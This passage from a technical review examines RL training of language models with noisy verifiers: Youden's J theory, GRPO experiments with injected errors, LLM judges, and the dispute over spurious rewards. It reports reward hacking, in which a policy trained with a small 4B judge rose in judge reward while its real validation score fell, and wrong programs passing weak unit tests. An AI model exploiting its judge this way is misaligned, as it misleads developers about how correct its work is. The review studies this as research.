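| Accepts 70% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 61% |

The two imperfect verifiers have the same J, but the policy learns about 11% faster from the stricter one. The stricter verifier accepts fewer answers, so σ is smaller and each acceptance counts for more. If the policy gets only 30% of its answers wrong, the two gaps swap and it learns faster from the lenient verifier. Equal J guarantees the same direction of learning but not the same speed, and which verifier is faster depends on how good the policy already is.

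The kind of error also affects how fast p falls late in training. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If there are any false negatives, it eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t. Suppose both error rates are 10%, so that J is 0.8, and half of the policy's answers are wrong at the start. According to the equation, getting down to 1% wrong takes about 2.3 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and getting down to 0.1% takes about six times as many.

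That contrast is weaker in real groups. It arises because the standard deviation σ under a perfect verifier shrinks toward zero late in training, which magnifies the few remaining mistakes. In a group of eight answers, the smallest nonzero σ is about 0.33, so the magnification soon reaches a limit.

Rad and colleagues then extend the model to several kinds of good and bad answers, such as different methods for the same problem. The direction of learning still depends only on J. When J is positive, the good method that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other good ones, so the policy loses variety even with a perfect verifier. Probability also spreads evenly across the bad answers, which slows their removal.

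### The code experiments

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation. They used unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its output, to determine whether each program was correct, then reversed some of these verdicts at random, at rates they chose. They trained the model using GRPO with eight answers per question and no KL penalty for 1,410 steps (about two passes through the data), and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt.

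| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The boundary between learning and reversed learning falls at J = 0, as the theory predicts. Every setting with a positive J improved the model, a J of zero left it almost unchanged, and a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of its ability. The policy learned even from a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs.

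The equation predicts the speed of learning much less well when J is below zero. At the model's starting accuracy, it predicts that a J of −0.1 makes the model worse at about one fifteenth of the speed at which a perfect verifier improves it. Accuracy should therefore have fallen very little in the time that the perfect verifier took to add 8 points, but it fell by 12.6 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that long answers explain part of this. A failing policy may write more programs that run past the length limit, and the software gives these a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

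The experiment also gives little evidence about final accuracy. The runs with a J of 0.7 and a J of 1 were still 2.2 points apart when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended and argue only that the curves are consistent with a common end point, but the curves are equally consistent with different end points.

### Which error costs more when J is equal

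At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the late-training rates, but those rates predict an advantage for the lenient verifier, which had no false negatives and did worse. The gap formula fits the result better. For a policy that solves 12.8% of problems, the gap is about 1.56 with the strict verifier and 0.68 with the lenient one. The real difference should be smaller, because the strict verifier would reject all eight answers in about 73% of groups (if every problem were equally hard), and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The strict verifier would still be slightly ahead.

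If this explanation is right, false negatives should lower accuracy more than false positives once a policy gets most answers right. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the GSM8K math problems, using every combination of false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points, and fitted an equation to the final accuracies. In the fitted equation, false negatives lower accuracy slightly more than false positives for the larger model, which reached about 60% with a perfect verifier and eight answers per question. False positives lower accuracy more for the smaller model, which reached about 40%.

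The gap formula predicts that pattern, but the evidence is thin. Each setting had only one run, and in the fitted equation for the larger model, a false positive rate of 30% *raises* accuracy by several points, a result that Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn readers to treat with care.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares clean and noisy rewards on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using three runs per setting. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. J was 0.9 in both noisy settings. The formula predicts nearly equal losses for a policy that gets about half its answers right, although an average over easy and hard questions could hide a difference. False positives may well do some extra harm that the formula doesn't account for.

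### What the theory assumes about errors

The equation assumes that a verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. The error rates can change over time, because the equation uses the current J to give the direction of learning at each moment. It predicts full accuracy only if J stays positive throughout training, and a policy that learns to exploit its judge can push J down. Errors that affect a whole group of answers at once also break the equation's assumption.

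Ordinary unit tests can make errors that don't average out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time. The average J may not reveal this. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers to a question are one correct program, 30% are one wrong program that the tests always accept, and the other 50% fail. The tests accept every correct answer and 37.5% of the wrong ones, so J starts at 0.625. But the tests treat the two accepted programs alike, so in this model the wrong program crowds out the correct one because it is more common, even though J started well above zero.

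Zhang looked for such damage by training a small coding model on 250 tasks, once with their original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred stricter tests per task. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, averaged over five runs. The share of reward that went to wrong programs didn't grow during training. The takeover in the example is clearly not inevitable, but these short runs with small models don't rule it out.

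### Whether training can create new abilities

If p starts at exactly 1, the equation keeps it there whatever J is, because the model never samples a correct answer for the verifier to reward. Rad and colleagues conclude from this that RLVR can strengthen ways of reasoning that the base model already has, but cannot reliably add new ones. They cite earlier findings by Yue and colleagues that such training mainly raises accuracy at the first attempt, and may shrink the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts.

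This conclusion is built into the model's assumptions. The model treats each question separately and gives it a fixed list of possible answers, and training can only shift probability among them. A real language model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can make a correct answer to another more likely. It also almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. In practice, a correct answer has to turn up often enough to learn from. If each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight answers will contain a correct one.

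The code experiments measured only first attempts, so they don't settle whether the claim is true. Any support for it has to come from work like that of Yue and colleagues. The claim also has little to do with noise, since it applies to a perfect verifier as well.

### Limited training, penalties and clipping

The prediction of equal final accuracy assumes unlimited training. Over a fixed number of steps, slower learning means lower accuracy, though the difference can be small if the run with exact rewards has already leveled off. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on GSM8K for 80 steps while the verifier reversed a share of its verdicts. With 10% reversed, J is 0.8, and the model kept 99% of the gain it made with exact rewards. With 30% reversed, J is 0.4, and it kept between 61% and 83%. In both cases it kept more of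 the gain than J alone would suggest.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports late-training scores for Qwen3 8B, with errors that reversed the verdicts on whole groups of answers. The average score was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 with 10% of verdicts reversed, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50%, where J is zero, the average was 0.355 and the runs differed widely, as expected if they were drifting. Some runs were still improving when these scores were measured, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

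Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested more directly whether extra computation makes up for errors, and concluded it doesn't. Going from 8 to 32 answers per question helped at every noise level but left a gap between clean and noisy training. In their appendix, however, the larger model did better with 30% errors of both kinds and 64 answers per question than with a perfect verifier and only 4 answers.

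This is an imperfect test of the theory, though. Rad and colleagues suggest that more answers per question would speed up learning, but in their equation the number of answers affects only the random fluctuations. Their prediction is about more training steps, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data. They stopped there because the training reward had leveled off well before the end at every noise level, which looks more like different end points than slow progress toward the same one.

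A likely reason is their KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that any such penalty makes p settle where the pull toward the reference model balances the push from the rewards. A noisier verifier weakens that push, so the balance point moves closer to the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gets 70% of its answers wrong, and the penalty is weak enough that a perfect verifier can bring this down to 28%. With the judge that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of wrong answers, the error rate settles at about 41%, and more training steps won't lower it. Gupta and Joshi use this result to reconcile the theory with studies that found lasting losses from random errors. The penalty also helps when J is negative, because it stops the policy short of complete collapse.

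The analysis also leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update. Rad and colleagues prove that clipping makes no difference when the steps are small enough, because the policy never reaches the limit, but real steps can be larger. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri in which random errors lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result with noisy feedback by about 6 points.

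J appears to mispredict the direction of learning in at least one case. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although an average J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Qwen2.5-7B, trained in the same study with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard math benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. J describes only the verifier, so it can't explain why one model collapsed and the other learned almost as well as with clean rewards.

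## Code training with injected errors and real judges

Youden's index measures how often a verifier errs on correct and wrong answers, but not how those errors are grouped. One verifier might misjudge scattered answers, while another with the same index misjudges every answer to some questions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye compared such error patterns by injecting errors into a coding task in four ways. They then replaced the real tests with language models that predicted the test results.

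The paper's first version, from April 2026, concluded that training tolerates error rates of up to 15% without significant loss. It also advised developers to make verifiers precise even if they reject more correct answers. The revised version adds more runs, claims no general threshold and no longer presents its results as support for that advice.

Plesner and colleagues used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each problem has three unit tests. The main policies were Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, trained using GRPO with 16 answers per question. There was no KL penalty, so a pull toward a reference model can't explain any lasting losses.

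Every 20 steps, the policy wrote 16 answers to each validation problem, and the real tests scored them. A score of 1 would mean every answer passed every test. Without injected errors, the best scores averaged 0.900 for Qwen3 8B and 0.905 for GLM4 9B.

### Four ways to reverse a test result

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one problem, and each program's reward is the share of tests it passes:

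| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | 2/3 |
| C | pass | fail | fail | 1/3 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

An error can reverse one cell of this table, one row, one column or the whole table, with very different effects on the rewards:

| What the error reverses | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Reward of D |
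|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result (B on test 3) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All results of one program (D) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| One test for every program (test 2) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Every result for the problem | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Reversing the whole table looks like the worst case, since it turns the ranking upside down. It is actually fairly harmless as long as it doesn't happen too often. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the group's average μ becomes 1 − μ and the standard deviation σ stays the same. Every advantage A therefore becomes −A. If this happens to a fraction p of the groups, the average advantage is

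(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With 20% errors, the average signal still points in the right direction and is 60% as strong as under clean rewards. It falls to zero at 50% errors. Each reversed group pushes the policy the wrong way at full strength, but below 50% errors the other groups outweigh the reversed ones.

Errors on single answers also multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − 2p, so J is the same. The results differ because of the division by σ. Take a group in which 15 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Under clean rewards, the advantage of the wrong answer is 4.13 below that of the others. This gap shrinks on average to 80% of its clean value with 10% whole-group errors, and to about 59% with 10% errors on single answers. It shrinks more with single-answer errors because the verifier usually rejects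 some correct answers as well, which spreads the negative advantage over several answers instead of one.

Errors on single answers do more harm in groups where every answer is right. With clean rewards, every answer in these groups has zero advantage, and reversing the whole group's rewards doesn't change that, since all 16 remain identical. With a 10% error rate on single answers, all 16 verdicts match only 19% of the time. In the other 81%, training randomly discourages some correct answers and reinforces others. These effects tend to cancel out over a long run, but they add noise to every update, and these groups become more common as the policy improves.

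The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi, who worked from the first version, report that 10% errors on single answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. With whole-group errors of up to 15%, the best score stayed within 2 points of the clean run.

The formula (1 − 2p)A describes the average update to a fixed policy before clipping, so it doesn't predict the course of a whole run. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so an update and its reversal no longer cancel exactly once the policy has moved far enough to reach the clipping limits. The optimizer, Adam, also rescales each update according to the size of recent ones, so a signal 60% as strong needn't produce steps 60% as large.

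### Which arrangement real verifiers resemble

Real errors do seem to cluster within groups. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected eight answers from a small Qwen model to each of 24,998 math questions and scored them with simple rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means all eight verdicts are right or wrong together. Eight verdicts this correlated carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

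The clustering depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units attached and about 0.69 for answers with square roots, which a checker either can or can't read. Xin cautions that question difficulty may explain part of the correlation, because a hard question can raise the error rate for all eight answers.

Clustered errors differ from reversed groups, though. A checker that can't parse square roots rejects the correct answers in a group as well as the wrong ones, so every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This does less harm in a single step than a reversal, but it happens every time the question comes up, whereas the injected errors changed with each pass through the data.

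### What happened as errors increased

The most thorough comparison covers 37 runs of Qwen3 8B, 33 with whole-group errors and 4 with clean rewards. Plesner and colleagues averaged each run's scores at steps 239 and 259, near the end of the shared training period. Using two fixed steps avoids a bias in the first version, which used each run's best score and so favored runs with more evaluations, since they had more chances to score high by luck.

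| Groups reversed | Average signal left | Runs | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 3 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 80% | 6 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 70% | 4 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 60% | 4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 20% | 4 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
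| 50% | 0% | 4 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With error rates up to 20%, the average score drops by less than a point. The drop is about 2 points at 30% and grows quickly after that. The policy can evidently lose more than half of its average signal and still learn most of what it could from these 374 problems in the available steps, but it can't when only a fifth of the signal is left.

The intervals are wide because there are so few runs. At 20% errors, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost 3 points to a small gain. "Within 1 point" describes the averages, and the true loss could be larger. The last interval extends below the lowest possible score because the formula assumes bell-shaped data and was applied to four runs with very different final scores.

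Additional runs reversed one comparison in the first version, where a few runs had made Qwen3 4B look more robust than the larger Qwen3 8B. With 40% errors, the best score of the 8B model initially averaged 0.769, compared with 0.804 for the 4B model. The additional runs raised the 8B average to about 0.817.

The validation set has only 90 problems, which also limits precision. One problem is worth 1.1 percentage points, more than the estimated loss at any error rate up to 20%. The intervals cover differences between runs on these problems, but not how the results would change with a different set.

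Ordinary training settings, such as how the policy samples tokens, can matter more than these errors. Plesner and colleagues normally let the policy sample from all possible next tokens. With no injected errors, restricting it to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability lowered the best score from 0.901 to 0.829 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.905 to 0.817 for GLM4 9B. Restricted sampling probably makes the 16 answers more alike, which leaves GRPO less to compare. A developer with a moderately noisy verifier might gain more by checking such settings than by removing the last few errors.

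### Replacing the tests with language models

Plesner and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B using verdicts from a Qwen3 judge, once with a 4-billion-parameter judge and once with a 30-billion-parameter one. The judge read a program and one test, then decided whether the program would pass without running it. The real tests still determined the validation score.

| Source of training rewards | Best validation score |
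|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 |
| 4B judge | 0.704 |

The policy trained with the 30B judge scored within 3 points of the one trained with real tests. With the 4B judge, which is half the policy's size, the validation score peaked early and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. That reward was also much higher than the 30B judge's, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the 4B judge, even though it produced the worse policy.

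Some decline after the peak is normal in this setup. In the original two clean runs of Qwen3 8B, the score fell from a peak of 0.901 to 0.864 at the end. But the rising training reward in the 4B run points to reward hacking.

Both judges had a *recall* above 90%, meaning that they accepted more than 90% of the correct results, and the 4B judge's recall was slightly higher. Recall doesn't measure how often a judge accepts wrong results, so a judge that accepts everything has a recall of 100%, even though the policy learns nothing from it. The 4B judge had lower *precision*, the share of accepted results that are correct.

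A judge can accept most failing results and still have a respectable overall accuracy. The 4B judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85 during training. At an F1 of 0.85, a recall of 95% would imply a precision of about 77%. If the policy's programs actually passed 70% of tests, that judge would accept about two thirds of the failing results, yet its overall accuracy would be about 77%.

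Such a judge has a J of about 0.28. Random whole-group errors with the same J would affect 36% of groups, and the sweep suggests that errors at that rate lower the best score by between 2 and 8 points. The policy trained with the 4B judge fell short by almost 20 points. This comparison is rough because it relies on assumed values for recall and pass rate, but it suggests that the frequency of errors alone doesn't explain the damage. The most likely reason is that a language model's mistakes follow a pattern. A judge that accepts a certain kind of plausible but broken program will probably keep accepting it, and training makes such programs more common.

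### Why the judge runs cannot show which errors matter

False positives may do more harm than false negatives, as Plesner and colleagues first inferred from the two judge runs, but those runs are weak evidence for it. There was only one run per judge, and the judges differed in more than precision. They presumably also made different kinds of mistakes, on different problems.

The precision measurement is also circular, because each judge graded answers from the policy it had trained. Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, its precision falls when fewer of the policy's answers are correct, so low precision can be a result of a bad policy as well as a cause. Testing both judges on the same answers would separate these two effects, and repeating the training several times with each judge would show how much of the 17-point difference in peak scores is due to chance.

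The paper also includes runs with unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, which seem better suited to the question. They can't answer it either, because of the way the errors were injected. One random draw decided, with probability *a*, whether to reverse every passing result in a group. Another decided, with probability *b*, whether to reverse every failing result. There are three possible outcomes for a group with both kinds of result:

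- Neither reversal happens, and the advantages are correct. The probability is (1 − a)(1 − b).
- Both happen, and every advantage changes sign. The probability is ab.
- Only one happens, so all the results become the same and the policy learns nothing from the group. The probability is a + b − 2ab.

Swapping *a* and *b* changes none of these probabilities. Apart from a negligible effect of the constant in GRPO's formula, a run that reverses 30% of failing results and 10% of passing ones therefore gets the same mix of training signals as a run with the rates swapped, so any difference between the two runs is due to chance.

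Gupta and Joshi list an open disagreement over whether developers should put precision first or maximize J. The advice to put precision first came from the first version of this paper, but under the revised analysis, the paper's experiments no longer support it. The argument now has to rest on other studies, such as Rad and colleagues' comparison of false positives and false negatives at equal J.

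### How far the title's claim holds

An imperfect verifier was good enough in these experiments when its errors were random, changed with each pass through the data and affected whole groups at once. The 30B judge was also good enough in one run, if a loss of about 3 points is acceptable, but the 4B judge was not. A developer who wants to use a small judge can't infer much from the results with injected errors, because the risk with such a judge is that it repeats its mistakes, and the injected errors did not repeat.

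Even the real tests consistently miss some errors. Zhang used the same exercises and found that, before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original MBPP tests failed a much larger, stricter set. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stricter tests, so training reinforced only suspect code in those groups. An audit found that just under half of these suspect programs were actually wrong, while most of the others had failed because the extra tests were faulty or unfair. In Zhang's training runs, the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones, although scores on new tasks were nearly equal.

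For Plesner and colleagues, this means that the "clean" runs weren't entirely free of noise and that a validation score of 0.90 probably overstates how many programs are correct. The comparison between noisy and clean runs can still be valid, because the same kind of tests scored both. It would be invalid only if noisy training changed how likely the policy was to write incorrect programs that pass weak tests, which they didn't measure.

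Another limit is that answers containing no program received a fixed penalty of −0.25, which the injected errors never changed. Even when an error lowered a correct program's reward from 1 to 0, the program still scored higher than an answer with no code, so the policy kept learning to produce code however noisy the other rewards were. Early in training, the models often reasoned in circles until they ran out of space to give an answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish, for which the feedback was always accurate. Even with 50% errors, where the test results carry no information on average, the best scores averaged 0.599. Plesner and colleagues didn't measure how often answers were cut short, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it probably makes noisy training look more robust than it would on a task where the format is already easy.

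There is less evidence from other models. Llama 3.1 8B reached a best score of 0.658 with clean rewards, and its best scores with noisy rewards ranged from 0.643 with 20% errors to 0.678 with 5%. Each noisy setting was run only once, so the higher score at 5% is not evidence that errors help.

The first version suggested that the errors might help, because occasional reversed updates could shake a policy out of mediocre solutions. It illustrated this with the Ackley function, a mathematical surface with many small dips around one deep one. An optimizer without noise got stuck in a nearby dip, while one with moderate noise moved on toward the deepest point. The revised version retreats from this argument. The illustration added random amounts to each reward rather than reversing test results for a whole group, and the surface has no separate training and validation problems, so it cannot show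 better generalization. The formula (1 − 2p)A already explains, without any hidden benefit, why the policy can learn despite the errors.

Plesner and colleagues also ran a small experiment outside programming, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that was more stable on these questions, and graded answers with a program that extracted the chosen letter and compared it with the answer key. In the paper's first version, they counted this experiment toward their claim that training tolerates 15% errors, but in the revision they call it preliminary. They tested only injected errors, because a judge without the answer key would have to solve the same questions as the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a small judge is good enough in that situation, which is where a developer would most want to know.

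## The dispute over training on wrong answers

In 2025, two groups reported that reinforcement learning in mathematics works even with very bad feedback. One group rewarded a model for matching answers it believed were all wrong, and the other reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Both saw large gains and credited them to what the model had learned in pretraining. In March 2026, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replied that many of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, and that models trained on answers that really are wrong do much worse.

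### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 49.4% of which it solved before training.

| Reward | Answers that earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Those that match the correct answer | +29.1 |
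| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Those that match a majority answer marked wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | +21.4 |
| Format only | Any that put something in the answer box | +13.8 |

Each wrong label was the untrained model's most common answer to a question out of 64 attempts. The dataset included only questions where a program found that this answer didn't match the answer key, so a correct answer should have earned no reward.

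Shao and colleagues argued that training had strengthened useful habits from pretraining. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although nothing ran the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, even with wrong or random rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without further training.

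Code can't be the whole explanation, because wrong labels helped as much as before on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward stopped helping under the same restriction. The researchers suggested that wrong labels might also work because many are close to the correct value, so they may reward reasoning that is mostly right. They added that a model has to finish its solution and state a readable answer to match any label, so wrong labels may partly act as a format reward.

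Random rewards are more puzzling, because they push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues traced their effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a limit of 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 can reach its lower limit of 0.68 but not its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore stop this token's probability from falling further but never from rising, so random rewards tend to favor whatever the model already found likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

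The February 2026 revision of their paper gives clipping as the main explanation and states that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the mechanism in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything directly, and argue that clipping mainly makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't always improve them.

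### Rewards reversed on 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, kept the correct answer key but reversed some of the rewards. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on 57,000 math problems, with four answers per question. When they reversed the rewards for a question, they did so for all four answers. The model's MATH-500 score peaked at 75.85% with no questions reversed and at 72.02% with 40% reversed. At 50%, training collapsed.

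They suggested that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave the model 0.025 points each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. The model's score peaked at 70.21%, then later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

This result supports their view that pretraining supplied most of the ability, but it also makes the tolerance of errors look less impressive. If the model can reach 70.21% without anyone checking its answers, checking them added only 5.64 points. Reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.83 of those points and left 1.81, or about a third. The loss looks small only when compared with the total gain of about 70 points over the untrained model, which scored about 5%. The one-third figure is a rough estimate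 based on peak scores, but it is not far from the 20% of the average signal that remains when 40% of groups are reversed.

Lv and colleagues also trained the model on open-ended questions using learned reward models of different accuracy, which is closer to training with a real judge than reversing rewards at random. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models on 200 questions. The model trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4 points above the one trained with a 75% accurate reward model. The model trained with a 65% accurate reward model did clearly worse.

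### Correct answers among the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 labels that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers failed to recognize the same answer in a different format.

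They then cleaned the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each question.
2. A program compared each "wrong" label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed because of formatting.
4. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-5's decisions by hand, added any errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample. The last sample contained no errors.

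This removed 16.4% of the labels, or about 2,500, and left 12,769 problems. If GPT-5 Pro lists a wrong answer as valid, the process may discard a wrong label unnecessarily, but that only makes the set smaller. Omitting a valid answer is more serious because it can leave a correct label in the set.

The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or the cleaning missed some correct labels. Zhu and Kang describe 16% as a minimum. If correct labels remain, their experiments probably understate the harm from training on labels that are all wrong.

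### Training on the cleaned labels

When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels, it scored lower than the same model trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (the last two are American mathematics competitions). The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for format. Training on random whole numbers as labels was worse still, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its score before training.

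The comparison with the format reward is especially damaging to the original claim. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels beat the format reward by 10.3 points, which suggested that the model was learning something beyond the format. With the cleaned labels, that advantage disappeared. Correct labels hidden among the wrong ones are a plausible reason, but Zhu and Kang also set their own batch size, group size and learning rate. Training on the uncleaned labels with those settings would show how much of the change came from the cleaning.

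The wrong labels were the model's own most common mistakes, so it could match them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for errors it already tends to make and so makes it less likely to try anything else. The average length of its AIME solutions fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points.

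They also mixed correct and wrong labels. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points with 100%. They conclude that no error rate is safe. The steady trend is better evidence for this than the drop at 10%. Two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, so one problem is worth 1.7 points.

Zhu and Kang next tested five improved versions of GRPO with 50% wrong labels. These versions change how the algorithm scales or limits updates, or which groups it learns from. One of them, PGFC, corrects the rewards using the verifier's error rates, and they gave it the true rates. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary from the study's sponsor, adds that on AIME and AMC the five did no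 better than the format reward.

Labels generated by the policy itself may be an unusually bad case, so Zhu and Kang also studied human errors. They took 600 items from the BIRD set of database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and 372 items (62%) needed fixing. Zhu and Kang then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and the corrected items. Models trained on the corrected items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a test set that others had corrected separately. PGFC did not reliably help here either. These results may be their most useful for developers, because the errors were real and the models came from several families.

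### Benchmark problems in the pretraining data

Scores on MATH-500 may also be misleading because the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 models seems to have included many of the problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

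Random rewards might therefore help the model recall answers it has memorized. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and training the same model on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards and wrong majority labels produced small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

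They also found that the untrained model scored much higher on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's question. Most of the apparent gain from training was a rise to the score the model could already reach without the template. So some of the improvement came from adapting to a format, which requires neither new skill nor memorized answers.

The arithmetic test is good evidence that wrong rewards don't teach mathematics, but weaker evidence that leakage explains all the gains. Choosing a better method can improve a model's results less on long calculations than on competition problems. Clipping would also favor any answer the model finds likely, whether it has memorized the answer or can easily work it out. Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they argue leakage can't explain. They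 also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the effect inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the study treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked, which assumes part of what it tries to show.

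### Which claims survive

The evidence no longer supports the claim that a model can learn mathematics from purely wrong labels almost as well as from correct ones. In the cleaned experiments, the model learned nothing useful from wrong labels beyond the format. Shao and colleagues have also become more cautious. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, they recommend that researchers testing a new training method include random and wrong rewards as controls.

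Zhu and Kang object that the errors in the experiment with reversed rewards were random, whereas the programs that usually check answers are deterministic and make the same mistake every time. Their objection limits how far the result applies but doesn't refute it.

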